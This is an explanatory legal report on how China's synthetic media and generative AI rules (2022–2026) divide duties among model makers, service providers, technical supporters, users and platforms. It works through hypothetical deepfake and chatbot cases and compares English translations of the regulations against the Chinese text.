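# Who carries which legal duty under China's synthetic media rules: model makers, service providers, users and companies that run AI agents

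## What do China's synthetic media rules cover, and who is in the supply chain?

Synthetic media is text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes that AI has generated or substantially altered. Examples include chatbot answers, face swaps in film clips, songs in imitated voices and the "digital humans" that sell goods on livestreams. China has regulated this content since January 2023, when its provisions on "deep synthesis", its legal term for the technology, took effect. Regulators have since added rules on generative AI services (2023), labels for AI content (2025) and AI companions (2026).

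Chinese regulators assign different duties for synthetic media to the firms that supply the technology, the firms that offer it as a service, the people who use it and the platforms that spread the results. Some newer businesses are hard to place in this scheme, especially companies that run AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) for other firms, using models they did not make.

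### From the model to the viewer

In a hypothetical case, a small company wants to advertise its joint-pain plasters with a recommendation from a well-known actress, without asking or paying her.

Several other firms have to act before that can happen. A model maker trains a speech model that can imitate a voice from a short sample, and rents it out through an API, which lets other companies' software send in text and get audio back. A software company pays for that access and builds a dubbing app around it. The plaster seller opens an account, uploads half a minute of the actress talking in an interview, types a script and downloads the recording. An employee adds it to some product shots, posts the video on a short-video platform and pays a small amount to promote it. The platform's recommendation system shows the clip to a few hundred thousand people, and some of them buy the plasters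 because they trust the actress.

Chinese law has a name for most of these roles. The deep synthesis provisions, available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), separately define the "service provider" (here the dubbing app), its "technical supporter" (the model maker) and the "user" (the plaster seller, since a user can be an organisation as well as a person). App stores that carry the dubbing app must make their own checks. The video platform's main duties come from the labelling measures, available in English in AGORA as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A viewer has no duties for watching the clip, but one who uploads it again has to declare that AI made it. The actress is outside the chain. She is not a customer of any of these companies, has agreed to no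 terms of service, and may be the last to learn of the advertisement.

The same model maker can be a technical supporter under the 2022 text and a service provider under the 2023 generative AI measures. This is because the 2023 measures, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, define providers to include firms that offer their service through a programming interface.

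China's algorithm register gives a rough idea of how many businesses operate at each point in the supply chain. Firms must register a public-facing AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead internet regulator, before launch. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations as of November 2025. Of these entries, 67.3% were generative AI services for end users and 20.0% were technical support that firms sell to other businesses. About three quarters of the organisations had a single entry. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance, with 23. Both also run very large social apps, so one corporate group can be model maker, app company and platform at once. Outsiders cannot use the register to trace the supply chain because its public entries don't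 include whose model a service runs on. They give only the algorithm's name and category, the organisation, the application, the main purpose and a filing number.

### Five duties

Five duties recur when lawmakers deal with clips like the plaster advertisement, and we can use them to compare legal systems that name the parties differently.

Machine-readable marking records in a file's data that AI produced it. In China the mark goes into the metadata, the descriptive information at the head of the file, and under Article 5 of the labelling measures it must include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Visible labelling is a mark that a person can see or hear. The plaster video would carry a notice on its opening frame, and the recording alone would carry a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm.

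The deep synthesis provisions require the service provider to check users' identity, which it can do with a mobile phone number, an identity card number or, for a company, the unified social credit code that identifies a Chinese organisation. For consent, the dubbing app and the model maker must prompt the plaster seller to notify the actress and obtain her separate consent, but neither has to contact her or see proof that she agreed. She can still sue. The news site Newsgd reports that in April 2024, in the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights.

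The last duty is to review content and remove anything unlawful. A deep synthesis provider must screen both users' inputs and the outputs, by software or by hand. It must also deal with any illegal content, keep records and report the content to the authorities.

These duties depend on one another. The metadata in the plaster recording names only the dubbing app's provider, so tracing the recording to the seller also requires an identity check at sign-up and a log of who made which file. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network logs to be kept for at least six months, so older logs may no longer exist (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2026).

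### The agencies and the four main texts

Several Chinese authorities share responsibility for AI. The CAC, which has offices in the provinces, coordinates them and writes most rules together with other bodies: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which supervises telecommunications; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; the National Radio and Television Administration; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency; and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The main body for technical standards is TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards.

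The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) published the generative AI measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), as a numbered order signed by seven agency heads. The dates and scope given below for the human-like AI measures come from *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

| Text | Issued | In force | Agencies | What it covers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
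| Deep synthesis provisions | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, with the telecommunications and police authorities | Internet services that use AI to generate or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes | Departmental rule |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six others, among them the education and science ministries | Services that offer AI-generated content to the public in China; in-house development and use fall outside | Departmental rule |
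| Labelling measures | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, broadcasting regulator | Visible labels and metadata marks, from the service that makes the content to the platform that spreads it | Normative document |
| Interim measures on human-like AI interaction | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, market regulator | Services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction; customer service bots and work assistants fall outside | Departmental rule |

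The four texts are cumulative, so a firm that sold an AI companion with the actress's voice would have to comply with all of them. The 2026 measures do not cover the plaster advertisement, because it involves no continuing emotional relationship, but the other three texts do.

### What binds, and where the fines come from

The last column of the table matters because an agency's power to punish depends on the rank of the text. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), statutes, which the Congress or its Standing Committee passes, can create any kind of penalty. Administrative regulations, which come from the State Council (the central government), can create any except those that restrict personal freedom. Ministries and agencies write departmental rules. Where a statute or regulation already penalises the conduct, these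 rules can only fill in details within its limits. Where none does, they can provide for warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets. Under Article 16, no document ranked below departmental rules can create a penalty.

Departmental rules still bind. Pi and colleagues place them low in the hierarchy and describe them as the main working instruments of Chinese agencies. But the deep synthesis provisions have no fines of their own; Article 22 refers regulators to "relevant laws and administrative regulations". For two of the five duties the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, then supplies a serious sanction:

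- A network operator that provides publishing or messaging services to users without verified identities faces RMB 50,000 to 500,000 if it refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious.
- One that fails to stop and delete prohibited information from its users faces up to RMB 10 million, about $1.5 million, in the gravest cases, and can lose its licence.

Both fit the video platform well. They fit the model maker badly, since it publishes nothing.

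The labelling measures have a weaker legal basis. In the question-and-answer text accompanying the notice that issued them, 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the CAC describes them as a "normative document" that fills in the detail of earlier rules. The Article 16 bar therefore applies to them, and their penalty clause refers to other laws, regulations and departmental rules. The deep synthesis provisions, which are a departmental rule, also contain the basic duty to mark and label, but not the platform's duty to check the metadata of what its users upload. The Cybersecurity Law's chapter on liability does not list a missing label among the acts for which an agency can impose a fine. A regulator who wants to fine someone for a missing label has to rely on another instrument, perhaps the 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation, a departmental rule on which the labelling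 measures are also based.

The mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day as the labelling measures, sets out how to place each kind of mark. The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard, while "GB/T" marks a recommended one. The standard is binding because Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory standards. Bad labelling also carries no fine under this law, because the matching penalty article covers only malicious programs, unrepaired security flaws and early withdrawal of security support.

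Agencies have used their limited room to set penalties differently in the two sets of interim measures. The CAC's draft of the generative AI measures included fines, but the final version dropped them, as the accountancy firm PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) noted. Where no statute applies, the authorities first ask for correction, and can order a suspension if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. The 2026 human-like measures brought back fines, set at RMB 10,000 to 100,000, or up to 200,000 where someone's life or health has been harmed.

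Regulators still have power over providers. A provider that has not completed its filing cannot lawfully launch, and some app stores now refuse apps without a filing number. If the CAC or the police see a larger security risk in a deep synthesis service, they can tell the provider and its technical supporter to stop signing up users. A month-long stop would hurt a dubbing app that depends on new subscriptions more than most of the fines would.

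Two other kinds of document carry less force. Policy documents, such as the implementation opinions on AI agents that the CAC and two other bodies issued on 8 May 2026, set out what the government wants but cannot create penalties. Judicial policy documents from the Supreme People's Court guide judges in applying existing law. The court issued its first on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). It covers deepfakes, among other subjects, and matters mainly for private claims like the actress's.

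A statute on AI may change these rules. According to DLA Piper's overview, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan of 12 May calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation but gives no timetable. The overview also lists an April 2026 CAC draft on digital avatars, which is not binding until the agency adopts it.

### The problem of dividing duties

The model maker and the dubbing app are best placed to prevent advertisements like the one for plasters, because either could refuse to copy a voice until the customer shows that the voice's owner agreed. The platform is the easiest party for a regulator to find, because it has a licence, an office and staff who answer the regulator's calls. The seller makes most of the profit, but may have dissolved the company by the time anyone complains.

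Putting the whole burden on any one of them works badly. The seller is the most obviously at fault, but fining a company that no longer exists deters no one. The platform can pay, but it cannot tell from the clip whether the actress consented, and if it risks a heavy fine for guessing wrong, it will probably take down a lot of lawful dubbing. The model maker could act earliest and most cheaply, though it sees only a voice sample and some text, and an audiobook publisher with a signed contract might send the same request. If it has released the model for anyone to run on their own computers, it doesn't see the requests at all.

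Each party knows something the others do not, which is a good argument for splitting the duties. But a duty can go unmet when one party hands over to the next. Under Article 9 of the labelling measures, for example, a provider may give a user a file without a visible label at the user's request, as long as the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The visible label then depends on the user, in this case the plaster seller, who has an incentive to leave it off.

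Chinese legal scholars regard the division of duties as unsettled. In *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, 杨, 李 and colleagues (2026), a working group at Renmin University's law school, list the allocation of responsibility for harmful content among the main challenges generative AI poses for content regulation. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) object that the measures on human-like AI interaction services leave unclear who is regulated, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers.

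The objection applies well beyond AI companions. Suppose the plaster seller hires an agency instead of using the dubbing app directly, and the agency's AI agents write the script, order the voice from the app and post the clip from forty accounts. The app has verified the agency's identity, but it has no record of the seller, who wanted the advertisement and took the money.

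## How do the 2022 deep synthesis provisions split duties?

A company's duties under the deep synthesis provisions depend on which of three roles it has, as defined in Article 23. A service provider is an organisation or individual that provides deep synthesis services. A technical supporter provides technical support for those services. A user uses these services to make, copy, publish or transmit information. The CAC's Chinese text does not define "technical support", so the hard cases depend on Article 2, which defines a deep synthesis service as using the technology to provide an internet information service in China.

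### Testing the definitions

A firm that builds a face-swap app on another company's model is a provider because it offers the service to users, even if it never trained anything. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide to filing algorithms with the CAC, tells such companies to file as providers regardless of what their supplier has filed. A company that is both provider and supplier for one algorithm has to file in both roles.

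An API seller's role is harder to determine because it can depend on who buys access. When the dubbing app rents a speech model, the model maker supports a service that someone else provides. But suppose a programmer employed by the plaster seller calls the API directly and posts the recording. The plaster seller is then using the model to make information, which fits the definition of a user, and the model maker looks more like the provider, with a duty to verify its customer and review the script. The provisions contain no test for telling these two kinds of customer apart, and the API seller may not know which kind it has.

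The role also decides who must mark the output, because Articles 16 and 17 bind only providers. Tencent Cloud's *FuseFace*, a manual page on the company's international site, documents an API that merges uploaded faces into a template picture and lets the customer add a logo to the result. The seller of a similar API in China could leave marking to its customer only if it were a technical supporter and not also a provider.

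The publisher of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fits these categories worst. Article 15 gives the strongest reason to treat it as a technical supporter. Supporters, like providers, must arrange a security assessment when they supply "models, templates and other tools" that generate or edit faces or voices, and a download is one way of supplying a model. But the supporter's other duties depend on a continuing relationship with a service, and the publisher may never learn which services use its model. It can prompt users about consent only through a licence that few people read. If the CAC ordered it to suspend its support, every downloaded copy would keep running. The provisions have no exemption for open models, so a cautious publisher would have its model assessed before release, though it is unclear whether a regulator would ever insist on this.

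Someone who runs the downloaded model at home is further outside the scheme. No service is involved, so no provider has to check or label anything, and even the general ban in Article 6 covers only the misuse of deep synthesis services. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the provisions as regulating services rather than banning the underlying techniques, a choice that matters most for home use. The person at home is still subject to general law, including the Civil Code.

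### The duties, article by article

| Article | Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not use a deep synthesis service to make or spread prohibited information, or for other prohibited activities | Everyone |
| 6 | Not use a deep synthesis service to make or spread fake news | Provider, user |
| 7 | Run management systems for user registration, algorithm and ethics review, checks on published information, data protection, fraud prevention and emergencies | Provider |
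| 8 | Publish rules, improve service agreements, and remind technical supporters and users of their information security obligations | Provider |
| 9 | Verify users' real identity, and refuse publishing services to anyone unverified | Provider |
| 10 | Review inputs and outputs, keep a library of features for spotting illegal and harmful information, keep logs, act on what it finds, report it and sanction the user | Provider |
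| 11 | Refute false information made with deep synthesis services, keep records and report it | Provider |
| 12 | Offer channels for user appeals and public complaints, with published time limits | Provider |
| 13 | Check an app's security assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules | App stores |
| 14 | Secure training data and follow personal information rules | Provider, technical supporter |
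| 14 | Where the tool edits faces, voices or other biometric information, prompt users to notify the person concerned and get separate consent | Provider, technical supporter |
| 15 | Review algorithms regularly; assess the security of tools for faces, voices, and objects or scenes that may affect national security or the public interest | Provider, technical supporter |
| 16 | Add a mark that does not interfere with use, and keep logs | Provider |
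| 17 | Label content conspicuously where the service might mislead the public; elsewhere, offer users a labelling function | Provider |
| 18 | Not use technical means to delete, alter or hide the labels | Everyone |
| 19 | File the algorithm, and display the filing number | Provider whose service can sway or mobilise the public; technical supporter "with reference to" the same rule |
| 20 | Assess the security of new products and functions that can sway or mobilise the public | Provider |
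| 21 | Cooperate with inspections, and suspend services on order | Provider, technical supporter |
| 22 | Face penalties under other statutes and regulations | Provider, technical supporter |
| 24 | Follow the separate rules on publishing, culture and broadcasting where they apply | Provider, technical supporter |

The provider carries every duty that involves looking at content or knowing who a customer is. The technical supporter is responsible for the tool's training data, algorithm, risks and paperwork. The forms for filing an algorithm divide the two roles in a similar way. According to Zhong Lun, a provider describes its products and their functions, while a supporter describes its plan for technical support. Only the provider's self-assessment has to cover content governance, marking, rumours and users' rights.

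This makes sense where the supplier sells software and never sees what customers do with it, but less sense for a hosted API, where the seller's servers receive every photograph and produce every fake. The provisions do not require the seller to screen that traffic, though it could do so as easily as the app, perhaps more easily if it is the larger company. The app can pay the seller to screen it, but the duty under Article 10 stays with the app.

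Article 22, the penalty clause, covers providers and technical supporters. It leaves out app stores, and it also leaves out users, so a regulator cannot use it to punish the person who uploaded an ex-partner's face. Users answer in other ways:

- The provider must act against a user who makes illegal content, for instance with a warning, a suspension or the closure of the account.
- The second paragraph of Article 22 has no stated subject. It sends breaches of public order to the police and crimes to the criminal law, whoever commits them.
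- The person depicted can sue.

For that last route, Liu and Ma (2025), in *The Normative Sources of the Duty of Care for Users of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point to the Civil Code. Article 1165 makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, and Article 1019 forbids forging another person's likeness with information technology. The paper also cites Article 13 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which sets out the grounds for handling personal information. Liu and Ma write that China's current AI rules do not regulate users directly. That is slightly overstated, since Articles 6 and 18 of the deep synthesis provisions do bind users, but neither ban has a penalty of its own.

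### Articles 8 and 10 in the Chinese text

English translations differ on who has the moderation duty in Article 10. Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, requires "providers and technical supporters" to moderate content and to review users' inputs and the results. Under that wording, the maker of a speech model would have to screen every request that reaches it through a dubbing app. China Law Translate's version, included in AGORA, gives the duty to providers alone.

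The Chinese text supports AGORA's version. The subject of all three paragraphs of Article 10 is the service provider (深度合成服务提供者), and the term for a technical supporter (技术支持者) does not appear in the article. Technical supporters therefore have no duty under Article 10 to review content, keep the library of features or report users.

Digital Policy Alert makes the opposite mistake in Article 8, where it leaves out technical supporters. The Chinese text mentions them, but only as people whom the provider must remind (提示) of their information security obligations. The article gives them no task and assumes that they already have obligations, which must come from the rest of the provisions or from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. A small app company must therefore remind even a supplier the size of Tencent of its legal duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the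 In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) is a clumsy machine translation of the agency's own web page, but it is accurate on both articles.

The two human translations, AGORA's and Digital Policy Alert's, misstate who must file under Article 19. In the Chinese text, the first paragraph requires a provider to file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation", and the second requires technical supporters to file with reference to that rule. Both translations add providers to the second paragraph, which would require every provider to file and make the condition in the first paragraph pointless. Both also name the telecommunications department as the recipient of reports of illegal content under Article 10, while the Chinese text names the cyberspace authorities.

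The Chinese text leaves it unclear how the condition about public opinion applies to a technical supporter, which often has no public audience. The law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), reads the condition as covering both service providers and technical supporters. In practice the condition excludes few firms. The lawyers 王 and 杨, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, advise that almost any service that gives information to the public may meet it.

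### A face-swap app, step by step

Zao, a Chinese app that went viral in 2019, put users' faces onto actors in film clips and music videos. It needed only a few selfies and about ten seconds, according to the news site KrASIA. The messaging app WeChat soon stopped its users from sharing the clips, citing privacy. Zao came before the provisions, but suppose a start-up launches a similar app now, using a face-fusion API from a larger supplier, and a user puts a colleague's face on a dancer in a nightclub video.

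Before launch, the supplier must assess the security of its face tool, or hire a professional body to do it, and file as a technical supporter. The start-up must also assess its own tool and file as a provider. If the app can sway or mobilise the public, Article 20 requires a security assessment of the new product as well. Zhong Lun warns that filing can take more than two months, although the CAC has thirty working days to finish it. The start-up can hardly skip filing, because some app stores, including those of Huawei, OPPO, vivo and Xiaomi, list deep synthesis apps only after filing, according to 王 and 杨.

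The user signs up with a phone number, which the start-up verifies, and accepts a service agreement. When the user uploads the colleague's photograph, the consent rule in Article 14 applies. As with the dubbing app, the start-up must prompt the user to get separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use rather than general agreement to terms, from "the individual who is edited". That phrase clearly covers the colleague and may also cover the dancer, whose face the app removes, though few users would think to ask the dancer.

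The supplier must also give the user this prompt. It has no direct interface with the user, so its contract with the start-up will probably require the start-up to show it. Han Kun advises companies to build a separate consent pop-up into the editing process, but a user can get past it by lying.

The user must get consent from the person depicted. Early press coverage made the rule sound much stricter. Quartz reported that companies had to get consent before making a deepfake of someone, and The Diplomat (2023) described a ban on deepfakes made "without user consent". Still, the prompt may not be enough to protect the start-up, which handles the colleague's face data itself and needs a lawful ground for that under the Personal Information Protection Law.

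Next, the start-up has to review the photograph, the video and the finished clip. Its library of features may catch nudity or a well-known politician, but probably not a stranger's face on a clothed dancer, because nothing in the picture shows that consent is missing.

Article 17 lists face replacement, so the start-up must label the clip conspicuously if it might mislead the public. It must also add the less obtrusive mark required by Article 16 and keep a log. The user crops out the label, which Article 18 forbids, and posts the clip on a video platform. The provisions give the platform no duties unless it offers deep synthesis itself.

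A friend shows the clip to the colleague, who complains to the start-up. The colleague doesn't need an account, because Article 12 opens the complaints channel to the public. The start-up has to handle the complaint, and if the clip is illegal, it must keep records, report it to the authorities and act against the user, whom it can find through the verified phone number. The colleague can also sue the user under the Civil Code. Inspectors can ask the supplier for technical help and data, but the supplier never had to look at the clip its servers made.

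### The January 2022 draft

The CAC's January 2022 draft, translated as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), had categories for providers and users but not for technical supporters. "Provider" covered any organisation that offered a deep synthesis service or gave technical support to one, so the duty to review inputs and outputs would have applied to model makers as well as app operators. The final text defined technical supporters separately and left them out of the articles on content. It also extended the definition of provider to individuals, so a lone developer who offers a deep synthesis app now counts.

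Chinese regulators had already used the category in December 2019, when the CAC explained that new rules on online audio and video would clarify how providers, and the bodies that gave them technical support, had to manage content security. The 2022 provisions also covered technical supporters but gave them narrower duties, centred on the tool.

Several other changes helped companies. The CAC dropped the draft's fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000, which would have applied to breaches of most provider duties where the firm refused to correct the fault or the case was serious. It also dropped a requirement that providers be able to recognise and trace their own content after publication, and a duty to stop transmitting any clip that lacked its visible label until someone added one. Without that last duty, nobody had to act on the cropped nightclub clip for its missing label alone until the 2025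 labelling measures gave platforms a role.

Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft required the consent prompt only for "significant" editing of faces and voices, while the final version requires it for any editing of them. Digital Policy Alert's translation of the final version still includes the word "significant". The final version also adds a ban on removing labels and a duty for providers to report illegal content to the authorities.

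### Early assessments

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, assessed the draft before the CAC revised it. They saw the government as making platforms more responsible for social stability, which could reduce online freedom. The final text strengthens that concern for providers, because Articles 10 and 11 cover "harmful" and false information as well as illegal information, and a company that must report what it finds will tend to screen too much. But the final text limits the review duty to providers, so a model maker that serves a thousand apps does not have to apply one filter to all of them, as the draft would have required.

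The Diplomat called the provisions "far more comprehensive" than the laws that some Western governments had introduced by then. A 2026 comparison, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, still rates China's rules, including the labelling measures, as the most complete on AI output. It finds that the rules do not cover AI agents, and that they cover AI systems' actions only through the provider's liability for its service.

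Liu and Ma criticize two of the rules for users. They argue that the bans in Article 6 are hard to enforce because they forbid illegal uses in general terms, without standards for particular technologies or settings. They also object to the second paragraph of Article 17, which lets users decide whether to label content from services not listed in the first paragraph. Users often gain from leaving the label off, so Liu and Ma would require them to label every deepfake, as the European Union's AI Act requires of professional users.

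The objection to Article 17 is weakened by the breadth of the article's first paragraph, which covers more than the content tied to a person's identity, such as faces and voices, that Liu and Ma describe. Its last item takes in any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so the provider would have to label a convincing picture of a bridge collapse that never happened. Users decide whether to label what remains, which is mostly light editing and content unlikely to mislead anyone.

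Their wider proposal is to ask more of users and less of the companies that build the systems. They reason that people who make malicious deepfakes usually know they are breaking the law, so no design requirement will stop them. That may be true of someone with a model on a home computer, but it is less convincing for an app, where design can limit what a dishonest user can do. If the start-up had accepted only faces that matched a live selfie, the user in the nightclub example could not have used the colleague's photograph.

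Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, called the split between provider and technical supporter "a positive step" because it recognises that one company may build a model and another may turn it into a product. Pi's main subject was the generative AI measures, which have no technical supporter role.

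## Why do the 2023 generative AI measures have only one kind of provider?

The generative AI measures have one kind of provider because the CAC defined "provider" broadly enough to cover both the company that runs an app and the company that sells it a model. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) translates the definition as "organizations or individuals that provide generative AI services through generative AI technologies". The definition expressly includes services provided through an API, so a firm that only rents out a speech model is a provider, as is the dubbing app that pays to use it.

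### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published a draft of the measures in April 2023 and the final text three months later. Article 5 of the draft made anyone who offered a generative AI service, or supported other people's generation through an API, responsible as the producer of whatever the product generated. A company that offered a speech model through an API would have been responsible for every recording that its customers' customers made.

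Article 9 of the final text still makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, but it adds "according to law" and no longer ties the responsibility to everything the product generates. The CAC's general content rules define a producer as whoever makes, copies or publishes something online. A chatbot company is therefore in much the same position as the author of the chatbot's answers, although a user typed the question. Article 9 also requires the provider to sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties.

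The new wording gives a court more room to consider what a provider could reasonably have prevented, but it doesn't divide responsibility between two companies that both count as providers of the same answer. In its 2024 ruling on images of the cartoon hero Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet Court applied the definition of provider to a website that called another firm's model.

The CAC also relaxed several other duties:

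| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that the data are truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective steps to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Provider must filter it, and within three months retrain the model or take similar steps to stop it recurring | Provider must stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report it |
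| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service offered to the public | Services that can sway or mobilise the public |
| Users' identity | Provider must verify it | No such rule, though the deep synthesis provisions still require it |

### Services outside the measures

Article 2 limits the measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies can develop and use generative AI without complying, as long as they don't offer it to that public. This exempts a bank's assistant for its own staff and a chatbot that a Shenzhen company offers only to customers in Brazil. The measures also cover foreign services that mainland users can reach. If such a service breaks the law, Article 20 allows the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures against it.

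The exclusion is hard to apply to companies that sell API access. The definition counts supply through an API as a generative AI service, but Article 2 covers a service only if it reaches the public. A model maker that sells only to software companies has no public customers, yet its output reaches the public if one of those companies runs a public chatbot. Latham & Watkins read the definition as covering such suppliers. A supplier whose customers use the model only internally has a good argument that the measures don't apply to it, but it may not know how its customers use the model.

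### Pi's objection

Yulu Pi, then at the University of Warwick, made the best-known criticism of the single provider category in January 2024. Pi noted that Article 7 of the measures was the first Chinese rule to mention "foundation models", the large general models on which other products are built. The CAC evidently knew that one firm might train a model and another build on it, yet it dropped the separate role for suppliers that it had created months before.

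Pi gives the example of a company that puts ChatGPT into its own public app through OpenAI's API. The company is a provider, so Article 4 requires it to take effective measures against discrimination while designing the algorithm, selecting training data, developing the model and running the service. But it has no access to the training data and made none of the design choices. Pi expects regulators to struggle to decide who is accountable. Pi also expects compliance to burden start-ups that adapt models the most, while the large firms that own the models have the data and computing power to fix them.

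Pi would replace "provider" with two roles, upstream model provider and downstream deployer. Deployers would collect complaints and report faults to the model provider, which would update the model and watch how customers use it.

### A chatbot built on someone else's model

Suppose four people start a company that answers tenants' questions about rental contracts. They pay for access to a large Chinese firm's language model, write its instructions, connect it to a database of housing rules and offer the result as a free app. They can change the instructions, filter questions and answers, and read the logs, but they can't see or change the model.

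Under the measures, the company is both a provider to its tenants and a user of the model maker's service. A user is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to produce content.

Article 4 applies to both providing and using generative AI. Besides the rule on discrimination, it bans prohibited content and requires respect for intellectual property and people's rights, as well as steps to make the service more transparent and its answers more accurate. If the chatbot advises landlords to avoid tenants from a certain province, the company can notice this in testing and add an instruction or a filter, but it can't find out which training documents caused the advice. Pi takes the four stages in the article as duties for every provider. The list can also be read as requiring each provider to act only at the stages it controls, which avoids requiring the impossible. The measures don't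 settle which reading is right.

Article 7 causes less trouble than Pi's argument suggests. It requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, to avoid infringing intellectual property in training, and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The four founders don't train a model, so their main task is to choose a lawful one. Pi suggests that a supplier's entry in the official register could be evidence that its model is lawful. If the founders later fine-tune a model (train it further) on twenty thousand old tenancy disputes, they will have to meet the rest of Article 7 for those files, which they can inspect.

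Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem and report it. Retraining the model is only one way to correct the problem, so a filter may be enough. The article also requires the provider to act against users who break the law with the service, for example by warning them or closing their accounts. A company that runs an app on another company's model can do all of this for its own app, but the measures do not require it to tell the model maker, whose other customers may be giving out the same illegal answer.

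The company is most exposed under Articles 9 and 19. Under Article 9, it is responsible as a producer if the chatbot invents a criminal record for a named landlord, and the model maker may be too. Article 9 also requires the two to have a service agreement, because the company is a registered user of the model maker's service, but it doesn't say how the agreement should divide liability. A small customer will probably have to accept the model maker's standard terms, including any clause that leaves it with the cost. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a provider to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithm works. The four founders could answer only by passing the questions to the model maker, which has no duty under the measures to help them.

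Pi is therefore right that the text gives small firms duties they can't meet alone, though fewer than the objection implies. But the single category helps the person harmed. The landlord, or a regulator acting on the landlord's complaint, can go to the company whose name is on the app without first working out whether the error came from the model, the instructions or the database.

### Filing and registration

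In practice, Chinese regulators treat the two companies differently, through paperwork that the measures hardly mention. Article 17 requires a provider whose service can sway or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The CAC developed separate procedures from this requirement, one for the service built on a model and another for the application that calls the model.

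Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for local companies, explains three procedures:

| Procedure | Who needs it | What the company submits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Firms that use recommendation or synthesis algorithms to provide information services, and the technical supporters of deep synthesis services | Letter of commitment, account of its security arrangements, self-assessment of the algorithm, text for publication | The CAC |
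| Model filing (大模型备案) | Providers of generative AI services that can sway or mobilise the public | Application form, security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, access to the API and test accounts | Provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC |
| Registration (登记) | Public applications that directly call a model already filed | The same as for model filing, without the security assessment report | Local cyberspace office |

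For a model filing, the company gets the form from the provincial office, assesses itself and submits its documents and test accounts. One account has the company's added content filters and one does not, so officials can see both what users would see and what the model produces without the filters. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the national CAC repeats the review and issues a filing number. A registered application gets a "launch number" instead. Guangzhou's guide describes registrations as also going from the provincial office to the national CAC, but the CAC's own notices assign them to local offices.

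The tenants' chatbot would need registration if its supplier has filed the model. The founders would still have to submit keywords and test questions, but not a security assessment of a model they didn't train. Pi's original example would fare worse, because an app on OpenAI's API could register only if the CAC had accepted a filing for that model. In July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store told developers it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the necessary Chinese licence, according to the law firm Han Kun.

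A company that fine-tunes its own copy of an open-weight model is harder to classify. The CAC's category covers applications that "directly" call a filed model through an API "or other means". Running an unchanged copy might fall into this category, but fine-tuning may make the model behave differently from the version officials tested, which is a good reason to require a new filing.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI products: an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial office. On that view, the founders must file an algorithm as a deep synthesis service provider, as well as register. Since 9 November 2026 companies have been able to make all these filings on a single website, which replaced the CAC's older algorithm and blockchain systems.

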